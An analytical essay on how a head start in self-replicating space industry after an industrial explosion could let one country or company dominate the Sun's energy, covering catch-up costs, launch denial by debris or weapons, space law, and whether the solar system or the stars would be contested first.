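A proportional share would be enough to make a temporary lead permanent. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system while its technology was ahead, its rivals could later match its technology but would have only a tenth of the solar system's energy and material. A revolution or a split within the country could still end its dominance.

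### What a head start is worth

Davidson's open question becomes easier once the lead is measured in doublings. Suppose two parties start with equal amounts of equipment and the same doubling time T, and one starts earlier by a time L. At every later moment the leader has completed L/T more doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

This ratio stays the same until the resources run out. If the ratio is r, the leader's final share is r/(1 + r). If the leader also started with more equipment, r is proportionally larger.

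| Lead | Doubling time | Ratio from equal starts | Final share from equal starts | Final share from a 60:40 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 1.15 | 53% | 63% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 8 | 89% | 92% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 16 | 94% | 96% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 4,096 | 99.98% | 99.98% |

A country with 60% of world output could take 90% of the solar system through a head start alone, provided its rivals were slow enough to follow. Going from 60:40 to 90:10 raises the ratio from 1.5 to 9, a sixfold increase that takes about 2.6 doublings. With a one-year doubling time, the country would need to start two years and seven months before its rivals. With a one-month doubling time, it would need 11 weeks. A six-month lead at one doubling a year would give it only 68%.

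Even a small share of the Sun's output would be an enormous amount of energy. In the second row of the table, the follower ends up with a third of that output from an equal start, nearly seven trillion times what humans use now. It would be poor only compared with the leader, though a leader with twice as much energy could be a serious military threat.

The formula's weakest assumption is that both sides double equally fast, because a small advantage in speed can outweigh a head start. Suppose the leader starts four years early and doubles every year, while the follower doubles every 0.9 years. If the job takes about 48 doublings, as dismantling Mercury would, the follower would overtake the leader after 40 years and finish with about 62% of everything. The follower might well be faster, since it could copy working designs and avoid the leader's mistakes. But the leader would have had longer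 to improve its machines. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) lists those extra chances to iterate among the advantages of moving first.

### The price of catching up

A follower can also make up for lost time by starting with more equipment. The forecast of a swarm built in 20 to 60 years includes an estimate of the cost. The leader's collector area would grow about 80-fold in four years and about 150-fold in five, so if the leader had initially spent $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up, and one starting five years later would need $75 billion.

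The estimated 80-fold increase over the first four years is about 6.3 doublings, or one every 7.6 months. This is close to the eight months implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury. But going from 80-fold to 150-fold in the fifth year implies a doubling time of about 13 months. Since growth isn't steady, the figures are only a rough guide to later years.

The forecast seems too pessimistic about large states when it suggests that a rival might be unable to build and launch $40 billion worth of collectors in time. Even if the whole sum were spent on launches at $1,500 per kilogram, it would put about 27,000 tonnes into low Earth orbit, which would take 270 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. At the four flights a day that Starmind would need, those launches would take less than ten weeks. But the cost of catching up rises quickly as the lead grows. If the pace of the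 first four years continued, matching a ten-year lead would cost nearly $30 trillion. Sytsma found the same pattern in the RAND simulations, where a follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small.

Holding the best sites would add little to a lead. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that a leader who filled the best orbits and took the best lunar sites would add $49–73 billion to a rival's cost of building a comparable presence in space, or 5–7% of a build costing about $1 trillion. By the head-start formula, a rival that got 5–7% less equipment for its money would be four or five weeks behind at one doubling a year.

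### Swarms that shade one another

The formula assumes that each party keeps the light it has captured, but a collector can lose its light to another one closer to the Sun. A swarm that covers a tenth of the sky as seen from the Sun blocks, on average, a tenth of the sunlight that would reach everything farther out. The swarm re-emits the blocked energy mostly as infrared light, from which ordinary solar cells get almost no power.

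Shading can help a latecomer, because a swarm closer to the Sun needs much less area to catch the same light. Collectors at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun catch nine times as much light per square metre as collectors at three tenths. A latecomer in the closer orbit could therefore catch as much light as the leader with a ninth of the collector area. That would offset a lead of 3.2 doublings, which is more than the lead needed to turn a 60:40 split into a 90:10 split.

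The leader could respond by building even closer, and the race inward would continue until the collectors melted or needed radiators too heavy to be worth building. This makes a stable division of the Sun's light harder to imagine, since whoever could make collectors work closest to the Sun could take any of the light before it reached the others. But that party might not be the one that started first. Shading would also increase gradually, giving the owner of an outer swarm time to move inward, bargain or attack.

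### Why rivals might keep up

Copying technology can close the gap between two economies on Earth, but in space it would help mainly before growth began. The formula already assumes that both sides have the same technology, and the leader still stays ahead because it has completed more doublings. Copying can, however, shorten the head start, L. If factories in Germany, Japan and South Korea have used American AI to learn how to build advanced robots, several countries could be ready to send equipment into space within months of one another.

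Rival countries would also have strong reasons not to wait. At one doubling a year, a country that sat out a year would lose as much ground as a country today that stopped growing for 30 years. A gap of several years is therefore more likely to arise because one side can't start than because it chooses not to. It might lack capable AI or reusable rockets. A country that could start might still delay if it misjudged what the leader was doing or had more profitable work for its robots on Earth.

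A follower that could not catch up might still interfere. If it expected to end up with 6% of the solar system, it would have reason to threaten the leader's launch sites and factories while most of them were still on Earth. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of the analysis, so the table shows shares calculated without them.

In October 2026, Stone and colleagues gave about an 85% chance that growth in space would hand the first mover a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close. They gave a 10% chance that the balance of power in space would reflect the one on Earth, and a 5% chance that the first mover would gain enough of an advantage for complete domination. In their analysis, domination requires destroying rivals' rockets as they launch. These estimates are judgements rather than model outputs. They fit the arithmetic if space industry doubles about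 once a year and leads are short, but if it doubled every month, the 5% estimate for domination would be too low.

### Whether growth on Earth settles the contest first

The contest could also be decided on Earth, before anyone had built much in space. Energy use on Earth could double about eight to twelve more times. If growth speeds up with size, a country that started with 60% of world output would have more than 99% by the time its output had doubled eight times.

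With steady growth, Earth's limits matter more. A weaker party could put its effort into space while the leader was still expanding at home, and keep doubling after the leader had run out of room. But the leader could respond with its much larger economy. If its output had grown 256-fold, it could send 256 times as much equipment using the same share of that output, which would make up for starting eight doublings late. The weaker party's best hope would be that the leader noticed too late or had too few rockets.

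Rockets may give the United States this kind of opening. Forethought's podcast discusses why SpaceX could bring the American share of world launch capacity to around 99% once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. If each side sent up equipment in proportion to its launch capacity, a 99:1 advantage would put the United States 6.6 doublings ahead. That lead would matter much less if China's larger industry could build a comparable fleet within a few years, which an industrial explosion in China would make easier.

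The forecast that supplied the catch-up costs attributes roughly 70% of the long-run outcome to competition on Earth and 30% to the rest of the solar system. That split is a guess, but it is right to give Earth more weight, because whoever leads on Earth can usually send the most equipment.

### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the rest of the world, though this is less likely than a country doing so. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to use this advantage to build factories and robots before another company caught up.

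In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would pass the rest of the world's $400 trillion after 8.6 months, less than two weeks before the end of that period, even on generous assumptions that include no growth elsewhere. If its capital took a year to double, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

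A company has one advantage over a country in that it can refuse sales that would spread its technology, while a government would have to stop many competing firms from making such sales. A company's main obstacle is its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. For this reason, Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates only about an 8% chance that an AI company's leaders take control of humanity's future on their own. The estimate assumes that superintelligent AI arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Torges considers an alliance between an elected head of government and a leading AI company one of the two most likely routes to such control.

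A company could start in space with 1,000 tonnes of seed equipment instead of half the world's factories. But rivals could do the same, and the company would depend on Earth for chips until it could make its own. If it couldn't do that until its industry weighed a billion tonnes, it would need Earth's chips for about 20 doublings. Its government would then have about 20 years to cut off supplies if the industry doubled every year, but only 20 months if it doubled every month.

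## Shutting rivals out by force: blocked launches, weapons and defence

Even a leader with a long head start would leave its rivals some of the solar system's energy and matter if they could get off Earth. Stone and colleagues therefore made complete domination depend on destroying rivals' rockets. Preventing others from leaving Earth for space is called launch denial.

Launch denial would have to be very thorough to work. A rival could send up a 1,000-tonne seed of equipment in about ten flights, so if the leader stopped nine rockets in ten, the rival would only have to launch about 100. But the blockade might not have to last long. If the equipment doubled every year, a three-year delay would turn an even split into 89% for the leader.

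### A rocket's path through debris

One possible method is to fill low orbit with so much debris that rockets can't get through. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse modelled a rocket crossing a shell of evenly spread fragments. The expected number of fatal collisions is

E = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area the rocket exposes to them, v their speed relative to the rocket and T the time it takes to cross. The chance of getting through is e^(−E).

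Moorhouse assumed that a rocket has an exposed area of 100 square metres and takes 500 seconds to cross the debris, and inferred the amount of dangerous debris from how rarely it destroys satellites. On these assumptions, about one rocket would be lost in two million launches. The risk is this low because the rocket is exposed for only minutes, while satellites stay in the region for years.

A debris cascade, also known as Kessler syndrome, would raise the risk. Moorhouse's simplest model of it is

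dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

where N is the number of objects in orbit, L the number launched each year, λ the share that leaves orbit each year and β the rate of collisions. The number of objects runs away if L stays above λ²/4β. With β at one in a million and 5% of objects leaving each year, the limit is 625 launched objects a year, and operators launched about 3,000 in 2024. If 12% left each year, the limit would be 3,600. Starmind's million satellites would mean more than 70,000 a year, about 20 times the higher limit, unless they dodged collisions far better than the model assumes. Moorhouse thinks a cascade is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if avoidance and clean-up don't improve and operators keep ignoring disposal rules.

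Even a severe cascade of orbital collisions would probably not stop launches. Moorhouse assumed that collisions would grind the debris down to the most dangerous sizes, added a factor of 50 in case far more mass was in orbit, and arrived at a risk 500,000 times today's, or 0.25 expected collisions per launch. At that rate, e^(−0.25), or 78%, of rockets would survive, so each success would take 1.28 launches on average and cost 28% more, as the study concludes. The study's working misprints the survival term as e^(−1), which would give 37%.

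| Case | Expected collisions per launch | Rockets that get through | Launches per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | Nearly all | 1 |
| After a cascade, pessimistic | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| The same with 50 times the mass | 0.25 | 78% | 1.28 |
| Deliberate release, pessimistic | 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The cascade figures are probably too high even for a pessimistic case. They start from a 100- to 1,000-fold rise in risk before any grinding down, but in the study the mass of debris grows only about 70-fold, from about 650 tonnes to 45,000.

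The last row shows how sharply the odds of survival fall once a rocket can expect several collisions. Moorhouse estimates that about a million tonnes of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst altitudes, would make launches unfeasible for unshielded rockets. That is nearly 70 times the mass of everything now in orbit. By the study's formula, each rocket could then expect at least seven collisions per launch, and only about one in a thousand would survive.

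Someone who released debris on purpose would need less of it. The study estimates that 6,000 tonnes, or about 40 Starship flights, could produce ten expected collisions per launch. But an error in converting kilograms to tonnes makes this figure ten times too low, and using a collision speed of 2 km per second, instead of the 10 used earlier, makes it five times too high. Correcting both gives about 12,000 tonnes, or 80 flights. The real requirement is probably much larger, because the estimate assumes that every fragment is the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Moorhouse suggests it could be 10 to 1,000 times larger.

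### Shields and inspections

Moorhouse is not very worried about debris, mainly because shielding improves a rocket's odds much faster than extra launches do. If each rocket would suffer 100 collisions on average, no practical number of launches would get one through, but a shield that stopped 99.9% of the dangerous fragments would let about nine in ten through.

Such shields already protect the International Space Station. A thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment, and the cloud of debris spreads out before it reaches a thicker wall behind. By the study's method, less than a centimetre of aluminium would stop a one-centimetre fragment, whereas a single wall would have to be 4.6 cm thick. Rocket tanks already have walls of about half a centimetre. Shielding a rocket the size of a Falcon 9 would add about 10 to 15 tonnes, and less in practice, because the first stage drops away before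 the rocket reaches the debris. But any shielding on the upper stage would directly reduce the payload, and debris designed to defeat shields might require much more shielding.

Debris would also be an awkward weapon for its owner. It spreads around the whole planet, so it would destroy the owner's satellites along with everyone else's. Dozens of launches carrying only debris would be hard to hide, especially since launch companies already inspect their cargo. The most dangerous fragments fall out of a 500 km orbit within days to months, so the owner would have to keep replacing them. Releasing debris from a base on the Moon would not help much, because the debris would need to brake to stay in low orbit. A leader whose space industry still relied on chips from Earth would also cut off its own supply.

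These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could seal off space for decades. They apply less to a short blockade, because today's rockets have no such shields and designing them would take time. If space industry doubled every month, a delay of a few months could decide the outcome. An unintended cascade would develop more slowly, over months to years according to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, which would leave time to adapt.

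### Interceptors and launch sites

Moorhouse did not study sabotage of launch sites or attacks on climbing rockets from the ground or from orbit, but warned that these could be far more effective than debris. A rising rocket is large, easy to see and full of fuel, and there are few launch sites. At any moment, most weapons in orbit are over the wrong part of the planet, while a rival can launch many rockets at once from one place. A leader with factories in space might overcome this by building thousands of interceptors.

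A nuclear explosion in orbit would be a cruder method. In 1962 the American Starfish Prime test, at an altitude of 400 km, disabled six satellites. According to the Space Force Journal, one detonation might destroy everything in low orbit within a month, and the radiation could remain too strong for new satellites for more than a year. The radiation would do less to stop a well-protected spacecraft that crossed the region quickly.

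The greatest danger of a network of interceptors is that if it can stop a rocket bound for the Moon, it might also stop a nuclear missile. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences and banned space-based ones, so that each side could still retaliate after an attack. The United States withdrew in 2002. A nuclear-armed rival that saw an interceptor network being built would expect to lose its deterrent as well as its access to space, and would have strong reasons to attack before the network was complete. Only an actor that already dominated Earth could build the network safely, and such an actor would have little need for it.

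### Dolman, Deudney and their critics

The idea that one state should police the way off Earth is older than the debate about AI. Everett Dolman, who taught strategy at a US Air Force school, proposed it in his 2002 book *Astropolitik*. He borrowed from the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who thought that sea power depended on holding the narrow passages on trade routes. Everything that leaves Earth passes through low orbit, so Dolman wanted the United States to abandon the Outer Space Treaty and "seize military control" of that region, in words quoted by The Space Review. The United States would then admit other countries for peaceful trade. The comparison with narrow passages is weak, because low orbit surrounds the whole planet. At an altitude of 500 km, the controlling state would have to watch nearly 600 million square kilometres.

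Dolman (2012), in *New Frontiers, Old Realities*, drew a more useful distinction between control (being able to use a region) and contestation (stopping others from using it). A state can contest space with missiles from the ground, but it must be in space to control it. Dolman saw no defence for satellites against such missiles except the threat of retaliation on Earth, and so wanted weapons in orbit that could hit the missiles as they rose. Dolman argued that rivals would not respond in kind, because catching up would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take years, while the United States strengthened its position.

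That last argument is weaker now that launch has become much cheaper and China has begun launching constellations of more than 10,000 satellites. The weapons would also be satellites, with the same weaknesses as the satellites they protected.

In the reply *Astroimpolitic*, Air Force lawyer Burris (2013) objected that Dolman predicted a war with China over space without saying what either side would be fighting for. A contest over the Sun's energy would give them a motive. Burris's other objections are stronger. Dolman's article ignores nuclear deterrence, although no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a full-scale war. And Chinese planners who read American calls to seize low orbit might prepare for the war Dolman expected. Dolman had been more cautious in *Foundations*, a chapter of the 2002 book, which calls domination of Earth from space "neither necessary nor inevitable" and says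 it is not desirable.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued almost the reverse in *Dark Skies* (2020). McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* (2021) compares the two books. Deudney expected rivals to wreck an American weapons network or build their own, and thought that rule by a single dominant state would be catastrophic. *Dark Skies* argues that large-scale expansion into space would almost certainly destroy liberty. It also warns that anyone who learns to deflect asteroids away from Earth can steer them towards it, and calls this potentially "the most powerful weapon of mass destruction ever devised". An asteroid 100 metres wide, hitting at 20 km per second, would have the energy of nearly 50 megatons of TNT, about the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Deudney therefore wanted an international consortium to handle asteroids, and a space programme devoted to arms control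 and protecting Earth.

McKenna doubts that these controls would work. Members of a consortium could still break away or misuse the technology in a crisis, and a ban on new weapons is hard to reconcile with developing tools to move asteroids. Nuclear powers are spending heavily on new weapons rather than preparing to disarm, and people will go on inventing. McKenna also cites Jonathan Havercroft and Raymond Duvall, who argue that even Deudney's cooperative order would leave the United States the dominant power in space. McKenna has some sympathy for American dominance but thinks that trying to achieve it could bring the world to the brink of war.

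These replies show why restraint would be hard to maintain while rivals expanded, but not that expansion would be safe. The asteroid threat would also be weaker between rivals who are both in space, because a diverted asteroid could take years to arrive and a rival that saw it coming could push it off course. Countries that had never left Earth would therefore be most at risk.

### Attack and defence as a swarm grows

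Attackers have the advantage as long as there are only a few installations in space. Satellites follow predictable paths, and a fragment three to five millimetres across can disable one (Byers and Boley 2023, *Space Security*). The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites with missiles. China's 2007 test left 3,527 pieces large enough to track, one of which disabled a Russian satellite six years later.

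Yet no country has deliberately struck another's spacecraft, partly because the debris could also hit the attacker's own. Byers and Boley estimate that Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test scattered fragments across altitudes used by at least 50 working Russian satellites. Countries would have less reason for restraint on Mercury or an asteroid, where wreckage would endanger few of the attacker's own machines and an attack might kill nobody. The owner of the first factory there would have to rely mainly on the threat of retaliation on Earth to deter attacks.

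A partial swarm would be much harder to destroy piece by piece. A swarm 0.1% complete, at 0.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would have about 25 trillion collectors of one square kilometre each. If it doubled every year, an attacker would have to destroy nearly 50 billion a day just to stop it growing. Small fragments would mostly punch holes in thin collectors without disabling them.

The attacker would do better to target what the swarm needs to grow, such as chip factories, refineries and the launchers on Mercury. It might also disable the software that steers the collectors, so that some drifted out of place and hit others. A dense swarm might then suffer its own cascade of collisions, with no air drag to remove the wreckage. An owner could reduce these risks by spreading out its factories and using several independent control systems, though this would slow it down somewhat. The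 attacker would probably keep the advantage until the industry could make its own chips and replace any factory it lost.

The sole owner of a mature swarm would be almost impossible to defeat. At one-third efficiency, beaming a millionth of the swarm's power at Earth would deliver more than 700 times the sunlight the planet receives. But if two rivals each held a large part of the swarm, both could fire beams this powerful, and neither could easily protect its collectors from the other's. Capturing the other's share intact would be far harder than wrecking it. So the solar system might never become defence-dominant, a state in which holding a place takes far fewer resources than taking it. Both sides could then lose a great deal in a war, which would give them a reason to bargain.

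Defence within the solar system is hard in large part because distances are short. A near-infrared laser with a mirror one kilometre wide could, in principle, focus its light to a spot less than 400 metres across at the Sun's distance from Earth. The light would take about eight minutes to arrive, so a spacecraft that kept changing course might escape, but a factory on Mercury could not. At the distance of the nearest star, the same beam would be about 100,000 km wide and take more than four years to arrive, so distance would protect a settled star far better than it would protect anything inside the solar system.

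### What Article IV forbids

The main legal limit on weapons in space is Article IV of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It bans stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for "exclusively peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there, though military personnel may take part in peaceful work.

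The second part of Article IV applies only to celestial bodies and presumably not to orbits or open space, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. Dolman's interceptors would therefore be lawful in orbit if they carried no nuclear warheads, but testing them on the Moon would be unlawful. The treaty also allows missiles to pass through space, even with nuclear warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. Some analysts think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out all weapons in space, but if the first part of Article IV banned all weapons, it would not have needed to ban weapons of mass destruction specifically.

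Exploding a nuclear weapon in space would also breach the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The ban on stationing one there is harder to enforce, because other states may be unable to confirm that a satellite carries a warhead.

Article IV is least helpful with equipment with both peaceful and military uses. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, and the term usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A tug that moves asteroids, a launcher on the Moon and a swarm that beams power fall outside that meaning, though each could do as much damage. Byers and Boley argue that a project's legality also depends on who runs it. They say a Pentagon research programme on building large structures on the Moon is inconsistent with the treaty, but that a civilian agency could lawfully do similar work.

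Attempts to close these gaps have failed so far. China and Russia proposed a ban on placing weapons in space in 2008 and again in 2014. The United States objected that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban weapons launched from the ground, and it blocked negotiations in a forum that works by consensus. Byers and Boley answer that states can increasingly detect such weapons, and that the draft did forbid using force against other parties' space objects. In April 2022 the United States announced that it would stop destructive tests of missiles against satellites. That promise does not cover wartime use or stop anyone from putting interceptors in orbit.

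## Whether the solar system or the stars would be contested first

One forecast gives Earth about 70% of the weight in deciding the long-run future, the rest of the solar system about 30%, and the wider galaxy close to none. In the first of three stages, one actor might take control of Earth with superintelligent AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, rivals compete for the Sun's energy, and whoever builds the dominant Dyson swarm wins the second stage. The third stage, a race to settle the galaxy, gets so little weight partly because the owner of a swarm could stop others from leaving, and partly because a galaxy of independent settlements would be too large for anyone to control.

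These weights are one judgement about where someone could win lasting control. They don't reflect where the resources are, since nearly all of them lie beyond the solar system.

### The Sun stealer and the interstellar conqueror

The case for taking the Sun first compares two imaginary actors who both want the whole galaxy and start in about 2040. The "interstellar conqueror" sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, about 4.4 light-years away. Its machines mine asteroids there, build a swarm, and use the swarm's power to launch probes at thousands of other stars. The "Sun stealer" builds its first swarm around the Sun and launches its probes from there.

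The Sun stealer seems to have the better plan, because its industry can start growing without first crossing interstellar space. The conqueror would need either a very fast rocket or a large array of lasers near Earth to push the craft and perhaps also to slow it down at the far end. A rival gaining control of the solar system could block the lasers, and the craft would shoot past its target. A rocket avoids that weakness, but it is hard to design one that makes the trip in much less than a century.

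This is a good argument if an actor has to choose one plan. If a probe takes few enough resources, though, the same actor could launch one early and build a swarm as well.

### How much energy a probe needs

An object of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 10% of light speed γ is 1.005, and at 99% it is 7.09, so the faster probe needs about 1,200 times as much energy.

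| Launch | Kinetic energy | Time at present world power use | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 kg probe at 10% of light speed | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 24 seconds | About a trillionth of a second |
| One 1 kg probe at 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 8 hours | 1.4 billionths of a second |
| Ten billion probes at 10% | 4.5 × 10²⁴ J | 7,500 years | 0.01 seconds |
| Ten billion probes at 99% | 5.5 × 10²⁷ J | 9 million years | 14 seconds |

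In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the minimum energy for ten billion 1 kg probes at 99% of light speed at less than a minute of the Sun's output. The last row confirms this. If collectors turned a third of the sunlight into power and launchers wasted half of that, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would take 86 seconds. (Their table prints ten times too much energy for one such probe, but their totals use the right figure.)

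Ten billion probes would be enough to send one to each galaxy that MacAskill and Moorhouse think is reachable. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40 per galaxy at this speed, because a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Their 1 kg probe also has no brakes, so it suits only galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would slow it down. A full swarm would need about 2.3 hours to launch 5 kg probes with antimatter rockets to every galaxy in reach.

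Launching ten billion probes at near light speed would require a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Even if Earth used 3,000 times as much energy as it does now, which is close to the limit for solar power on its surface, the launches would take about 3,000 years. But a partial swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light could launch all the probes in about a day.

There would be enough energy to launch a few probes much sooner. Sending a 1 kg probe at 10% of light speed to each of the roughly ten thousand stars within 100 light-years would take less energy than the world now uses in three days.

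### Launching, braking and self-copying cargo

Energy is the easy part of an early mission. To accelerate a probe to 10% of light speed at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a launcher would need a track 4.6 million km long, 12 times the distance to the Moon. A laser pushing a reflective sail needs no track, but it would use about ten times as much energy as the probe gained, because most of the energy stays in the reflected light.

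A probe also has to stop at its destination to use anything there. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, a fission rocket would have to weigh about 12 times as much as its cargo to slow it from 10% of light speed, and about a million times as much to slow it from 50%. An antimatter rocket with a launch mass of about 5 kg could stop a 30-gram cargo from 99% of light speed, but physicists have made far less than a millionth of a gram of antimatter. A magnetic sail might need no fuel, because it would brake against the magnetic field at the destination.

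The cargo has to be a machine that can build an industry out of rock. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and contains everything needed to grow an oak. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, from Freitas's 1980 design. With fission brakes, a 500-tonne cargo would weigh about 6,300 tonnes at launch and need nearly five years of present world energy use to reach 10% of light speed. An economy with 256 times as much energy could supply that in a week, so even the heavy version doesn't strictly require a swarm. But the cargo must be a self-copying factory that works with no help from Earth, which is harder to build than one near the Sun that can import its chips.

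### Whether an early probe would arrive first

An early launch gains nothing if a later, faster probe overtakes it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for waiting. If L is the distance, v₁ the speed available now and v₂ the speed available after a delay d, waiting is better when

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A probe sent to Alpha Centauri at 99% of light speed can leave nearly 40 years after one sent at 10% and still arrive first. For a star 100 light-years away, it can leave nearly 900 years later.

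A swarm might be ready just in time to launch a fast probe that overtakes slower ones sent earlier. If space industry started with a million tonnes of equipment and doubled every year, its owner would have 0.1% of a swarm after about 38 years. A fast probe launched then would reach Alpha Centauri in year 42, two years before a slow one launched at the start. If the industry doubled every two years, the slow probe would arrive first by more than 30 years. Early launches therefore threaten the Sun stealer's plan only at the nearest stars, and only if industry grows slowly or somebody finds a way to send and stop a fast probe without a swarm.

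Sandberg also considered a strategy of collecting nearby resources first. One group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight to a target 200 light-years away, arriving after 240 years. Its weaker rival would take 361 years by the direct route, but if it first spends 7 to 40 years taking over nearby stars, it can launch fast enough to overtake, arriving after 214 years at best. Sandberg warns that this fails if new resources take too long to put to use, and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years, which would use up all the time available. The Sun is the only large source of energy that rivals could start to use without an interstellar journey, so the strategy suits building a swarm around the Sun better than taking over nearby stars.

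A weaker party still has a reason to launch early. In Sandberg's simplest case, two sides with the same technology launch at the same time, and the side with more resources wins every target because it can send a slightly faster probe to each one. A party that expected to lose the contest for the Sun might therefore launch in secret before its rival was ready. It could also concentrate its energy on a few stars, which would work only if the stronger side didn't find out and do the same.

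### Which contest would be fiercer

Several features of the solar system make a contest over it more violent, though coming first isn't one of them. One is that the gains arrive quickly, since within days each new collector near the Sun gathers as much energy as it took to build. At Alpha Centauri, a 30-gram machine would have to double about 83 times before it had processed as much material as Mercury contains. At one doubling a year, a swarm there would be complete about 87 years after a launch at 99% of light speed. Few governments would start a war over a gain that distant, but they might start one over who gets the most power within ten years.

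Rivals near the Sun can also see and reach one another. A builder might pass off the early stages of a swarm as asteroid mining, but the waste heat would eventually reveal the swarm. Threats work because factories, launchers and home countries are all within range. A small probe coasting between the stars, however, is almost impossible to find or hit. After ten years at 10% of light speed, it would be a light-year away, and a beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would have spread to about 23,000 km across by the time it reached that distance. If the probe had changed its sideways speed by one metre per second at the start, it would be more than 300,000 km from its predicted position.

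Anyone who wanted to stop a rival from settling the stars would therefore have to act before launch, and so would anyone enforcing a ban on missions beyond the solar system. If rivals fought over the stars at all, most of the fighting would probably take place near the Sun.

Losses would also be harder to recover in the solar system than among the stars. A party that missed one star could aim for another, since the Milky Way has about 250 billion. But there is only one Sun, and a party that lost its share of the Sun's energy would also lose the means to launch many fast probes. The solar system is therefore worth more to each side than its own energy and matter.

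But having more energy than a rival would not settle every interstellar race. Doubling the energy of a probe that already travels at 99% of light speed would get it to Alpha Centauri only about 12 days sooner, but would save about 360 years over 50,000 light-years. For the nearest stars, once both sides could reach such speeds, launching two weeks earlier would help more than doubling the energy. If two rivals each came out of the solar contest with part of a swarm, they could still have a short and very tense race to launch.

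### Hanson's race for speed

The economist Robin Hanson described how a race between the stars could waste most of what it reached. In the model that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, sets out, "seeds" land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. The number of seeds that a colony can deliver to the next stars is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is what the colony has accumulated, C is the cost of launching one seed, and A is the number that must leave for one to survive the journey. If G is above one at the front of the expansion, some colonists can leave a little earlier or travel a little farther and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants pull ahead and take over the front. This goes on until G falls to one, when everything a colony at the front produces goes into launching seeds, and on average only one of them survives to settle a new star. Hanson compares the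 result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

The model depends on conditions that mostly don't hold near the Sun.

| Condition | Between the stars | Near the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed places | Likely | Partly true, since the law is weak but rivals can reach one another |
| The first to arrive keeps the place | Likely if defence is easy | Doubtful, since early factories are easy to destroy and collectors closer in can take the light |
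| Many independent colonies compete over many generations | Possible over a long time | False at first, with only a few states and companies |
| Technology has stopped changing | Plausible in the far future | False |

Enforcement fails at the frontier because colonists who slip ahead are too hard to catch. In an online discussion in March 1998, Hanson explained that colonists there already travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the difficulty of catching someone rises roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that behaviour at the frontier would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era. Near the Sun, they would still be close enough to coordinate. They might waste a great deal on weapons or on a race to place collectors closer to the Sun, but they could agree to stop.

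Hanson's model also supports taking the solar system first. When seeds face a constant risk in flight, colonists at the front do better to stay at a star until growth there begins to slow. Hanson tentatively suggests that our descendants, too, would not leave in earnest while their economy was still speeding up. An industry that doubled every year would have little reason to send much equipment away before it began to run out of sunlight or material, although sending a few small probes would hardly slow it down.

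It is less certain that a race to expand would use up the stars. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog, considers how much advantage a civilisation that cares only about expanding would have over one that stops to create good lives. The advantage is probably small, because extra energy adds very little speed near the speed of light. Sandberg likewise doubts that expansion would consume a significant share of resources. A civilisation that launches directly at distant galaxies needs only a few generations of colonies, so selection would have little time to act. But Sandberg warns that distant settlements could waste a lot through conflict if nobody had set good rules before they lost contact.

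### Why the stars might still matter more

Far more energy and matter lies outside the solar system than within it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of ten billion galaxies, with about 100 billion stars each, would mean 10²¹ stars. For someone who values resources in proportion to their amount, a one-in-a-billion change in who gets them would matter a trillion times as much as the whole solar system.

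First claims to stars might also last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, argues that if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, most star systems would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and in an auction they would go to whoever was richest. Either way, the outcome of the contest over the solar system would carry over to the stars.

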